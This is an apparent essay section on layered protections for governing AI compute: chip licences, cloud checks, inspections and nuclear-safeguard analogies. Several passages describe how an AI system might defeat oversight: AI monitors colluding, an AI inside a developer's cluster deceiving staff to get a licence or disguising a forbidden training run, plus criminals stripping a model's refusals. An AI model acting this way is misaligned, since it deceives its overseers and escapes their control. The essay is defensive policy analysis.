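These figures are invented, but nuclear engineers have measured the effect. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that about 1% of start-up failures in a pair of pumps disable both. If each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, independent failures would disable both about once in a million attempts, and shared causes about 20 times in a million. Common-cause failures can become rarer, though. US reactors had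 about 33 a year between 1997 and 2001 but about three a year between 2017 and 2020.

AI checkers seem to share far more of their failures than pumps do. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If their failures were independent, about 1.1% of harmful actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The failures of an AI checker and a fixed set of rules were almost independent.

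Neither the pumps nor Yang's checkers faced an attacker who adapted to them. A capable adversary will look for the shared cause, so its chance of success depends on effort as well as luck.

### What could defeat all three layers?

If the same key signed the chips' licences and the approvals that the scheduling software and the inspectors relied on, someone who stole it could get a forbidden training run past all three. A regulator could divide the key among several holders. It could also keep the inspectors' list of approved runs separate from the licensing system, so that a forged licence would have no matching entry.

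A dominant supplier can also cause several layers to fail together. Nvidia makes most of the relevant chips, signs their firmware and offers monitoring software that reports their location. A backdoor or serious mistake at Nvidia could affect the meter, the software that reads it and the evidence that reaches the regulator.

A government that controls both the law and the licences could defeat all three layers. It could exempt its own military project, sign the licences and tell the inspectors to stay away, and the chips and software would still work as designed. Courts or other governments could object, but only if they were independent of that government and found out about the project.

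The hardest shared cause of failure to remove may be an AI system that can both attack code and persuade people. It could look for a flaw in the scheduling software while convincing an official that a training run was urgent and harmless. Using other AI systems to watch it may not help much, because AI systems might collude, which Dung and Mai list among the ways safety techniques can fail. They also examine seven techniques for making models safe and conclude that the cheapest, such as training on human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis is exploratory and rests on judgement, but it gives a reason to prefer a protection unlike the existing ones to a slightly better copy of one of them.

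Suppose each of these four causes has an independent 1.25% chance of defeating every layer. Together with the one-in-a-thousand chance of ordinary failure, the total chance of failure is about 5%. Eliminating only the stolen key would reduce it to 3.8%, but adding more layers exposed to the same four causes could not reduce it below 4.9%.

### One rule against four adversaries

Suppose that a law forbids large training runs without approval, that engineers have built chips that stop working without a licence, and that cloud companies must check who their customers are and what computing jobs they run.

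A firm that openly requested a large unapproved run would get neither the licences nor the cloud service, so the layers would prevent the run. It might instead split the run among several cloud companies, each of which would see a job below the limit. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and cites a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the limit. The counts would expose the scheme only if the companies shared them or the licensing authority added them up. The regulator would then stop the remaining work and fine the firm. The firm would face none of this if it used a larger model's answers to train a small one below the limit, because the rule doesn't forbid that.

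A criminal group would have trouble gathering enough chips for a large training run. Stolen chips would stop working when their licences expired, and a cloud company that noticed a false identity could close the account. A skilled group might defeat the licence check on a few chips, but a large run would need thousands. The group would more likely download a finished model and use a few graphics cards to remove its refusals. The rule wouldn't prevent or detect that, so the police would probably learn of it only after an attack. Even then, the police might not be able to respond if the group's host country sheltered it.

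A state could make its own unlicensed chips or take apart licensed ones in a laboratory, and its courts would not punish it. Against a state, the layers therefore mostly help with detecting violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to do this: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power consumption, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They think the six are largely independent and that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology. One academic told them that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. If other countries have similarly few, inspectors might be able to identify most of the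 leading ones and offer them a safe way to report a secret project.

But these methods have to cover several ways of cheating. A state could lie about a declared training run, use a known data centre for undeclared work or build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever is least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only half of hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre, and its chance of getting caught is 50%. More monitoring devices at the declared sites wouldn't change that. I also doubt that, in a police state, the three methods involving people are as independent as they look, because one security service could intimidate whistleblowers, coach staff before interviews and hunt for spies. If the other governments found a violation, they would have to respond with sanctions or by ending their own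 restraint.

An AI system that tried to start a large run from inside a developer's cluster would first have to get past the software limits on its permissions. The chips would still stop when their allowance ran out, unless the system obtained a licence, perhaps by deceiving the employee who requests licences or by disguising its work as part of an approved run. The meter would count the disguised operations correctly but wouldn't show their purpose. A monitor might notice, or an engineer might find that the approved run was using more computation than planned. The developer's staff would have to respond first, perhaps within minutes, and the system might have deceived some of them. Legal action would come later and only against the developer, although the prospect of a penalty might already have led it to hire better guards.

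### What nuclear inspectors combine

Nuclear inspection has combined technical and legal protections for decades. A state that has signed a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of the contents and compare the results with the state's accounts, as NEI Magazine explains.

A count is certain only on the day of the visit, so inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA calls the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. An intact seal is of little use unless someone checked the contents before sealing the container, and a broken seal shows inspectors where to count again. The combination also saves labour. According to a later IAEA publication, a core group of about 275 inspectors covers more than 1,300 sites, and inspectors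 checked about 27,900 seals in 2021, or roughly 100 per inspector.

However, the seals, cameras and visits can all fail together, because they all need the state's cooperation. After American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, the IAEA could not inspect the damaged facilities in Iran. A year later it had no information on the country's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In November 2026 it still did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site in Isfahan or whether the site contained nuclear material, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports. Methods that work from outside the country depend less on its cooperation. Georgia Tech notes that since North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, other countries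 have relied on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. These provide some information, but much less than a visit.

Much of this system could work for AI chips, which are also expensive, countable and made in few places. Aarne and Petrie would supplement their chip register and random inspections with tamper-resistant cameras that show the machines without revealing their computations. Each device could also record when it was switched off, and the owner would have to explain those periods, since someone might have opened the device during them. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. This would make it harder for a government to move working chips to a secret site and write them off as broken, though it could still report them stolen.

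Aarne and Petrie would apply the same approach to manufacturing. International staff would watch the factory, chips would go to randomly assigned testing facilities, and a separate team would examine one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, that last check alone would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. To evade every check, an attacker would have to corrupt the factory equipment, the random assignment and the testing. It would be harder to do this with a single bribe than to defeat three inspections by the same team that way.

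The comparison with uranium is weaker for what happens inside a chip. Inspectors can learn a lot from finding a uranium container sealed and in its place, but a chip in the same condition might still be training a forbidden model, so they also need records of what it has computed. Ansari adds that border guards can detect radioactive material, while chips give off no comparable signal.

The comparison with nuclear accounting fails for a model's weights. Nuclear accounting looks for missing material, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transmit in about 27 minutes. Ansari cites research suggesting that copying a large file may be easier to notice than copying a small one, but someone has to be watching the network at the time. Aarne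 and Petrie warn that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Protecting weights therefore depends more on encryption and limits on outgoing data than on inspections.

Baker and colleagues also explain that the IAEA mainly reports violations to the UN Security Council and leaves governments to decide whether and how to punish them. An agency for AI chips would probably have to rely on governments too.

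### Can another layer make things worse?

Supporters of layered protection, often called defence in depth, borrow the idea from fields where failures can do great harm. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes it from nuclear reactors and computer security, and argues against relying on any single protection, however strong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends overlapping protections for AI, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

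The best-known objection is in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11 could make them less secure. Norman summarises three reasons. The guards may share a cause of failure, for instance if one secretly works for the attackers. Each guard may do less because others are also on duty. And managers may take more risks because they feel protected. Norman illustrates the second reason with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

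For AI, the danger is that a weak new layer leads people to neglect a better one. Suppose a regulator's inspections miss 10% of violations. The regulator then requires signed reports from chips, which miss 30%, and cuts back its inspections until they miss 50%. Even if the two fail independently, together they miss

0.3 × 0.5 = 15%,

which is worse than the original inspections alone. This could easily happen, because signed reports look rigorous and cost less than visits. Ansari has a related worry, that proposals which ignore attackers could create a false sense of security and delay better protections.

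Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's argument is a warning and doesn't show that extra guards are useless. The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are worthless. Bunn assumes instead that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, which makes six guards about 91% effective together. Extra guards can also help one another, for example by allowing a rule that every critical task requires two people.

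Theory cannot settle which model is right, so Bunn recommends testing. American nuclear sites must plan for an attack of a specified size and skill, and mock attackers then try to break in. These exercises are less realistic because the guards know they are being tested, but they have exposed weaknesses that the sites could correct.

I think this answers the objection well, provided that regulators don't cut back an existing protection until a new one has passed such a test. The mock attackers should be free to target any of the chip, the scheduling software and the officials who grant approval, as a real adversary would. Testing each layer separately could miss a stolen key that works against all of them. Testers can already attack the software and try to deceive the officials, but a full test of the example rule isn't possible until someone builds the chip.
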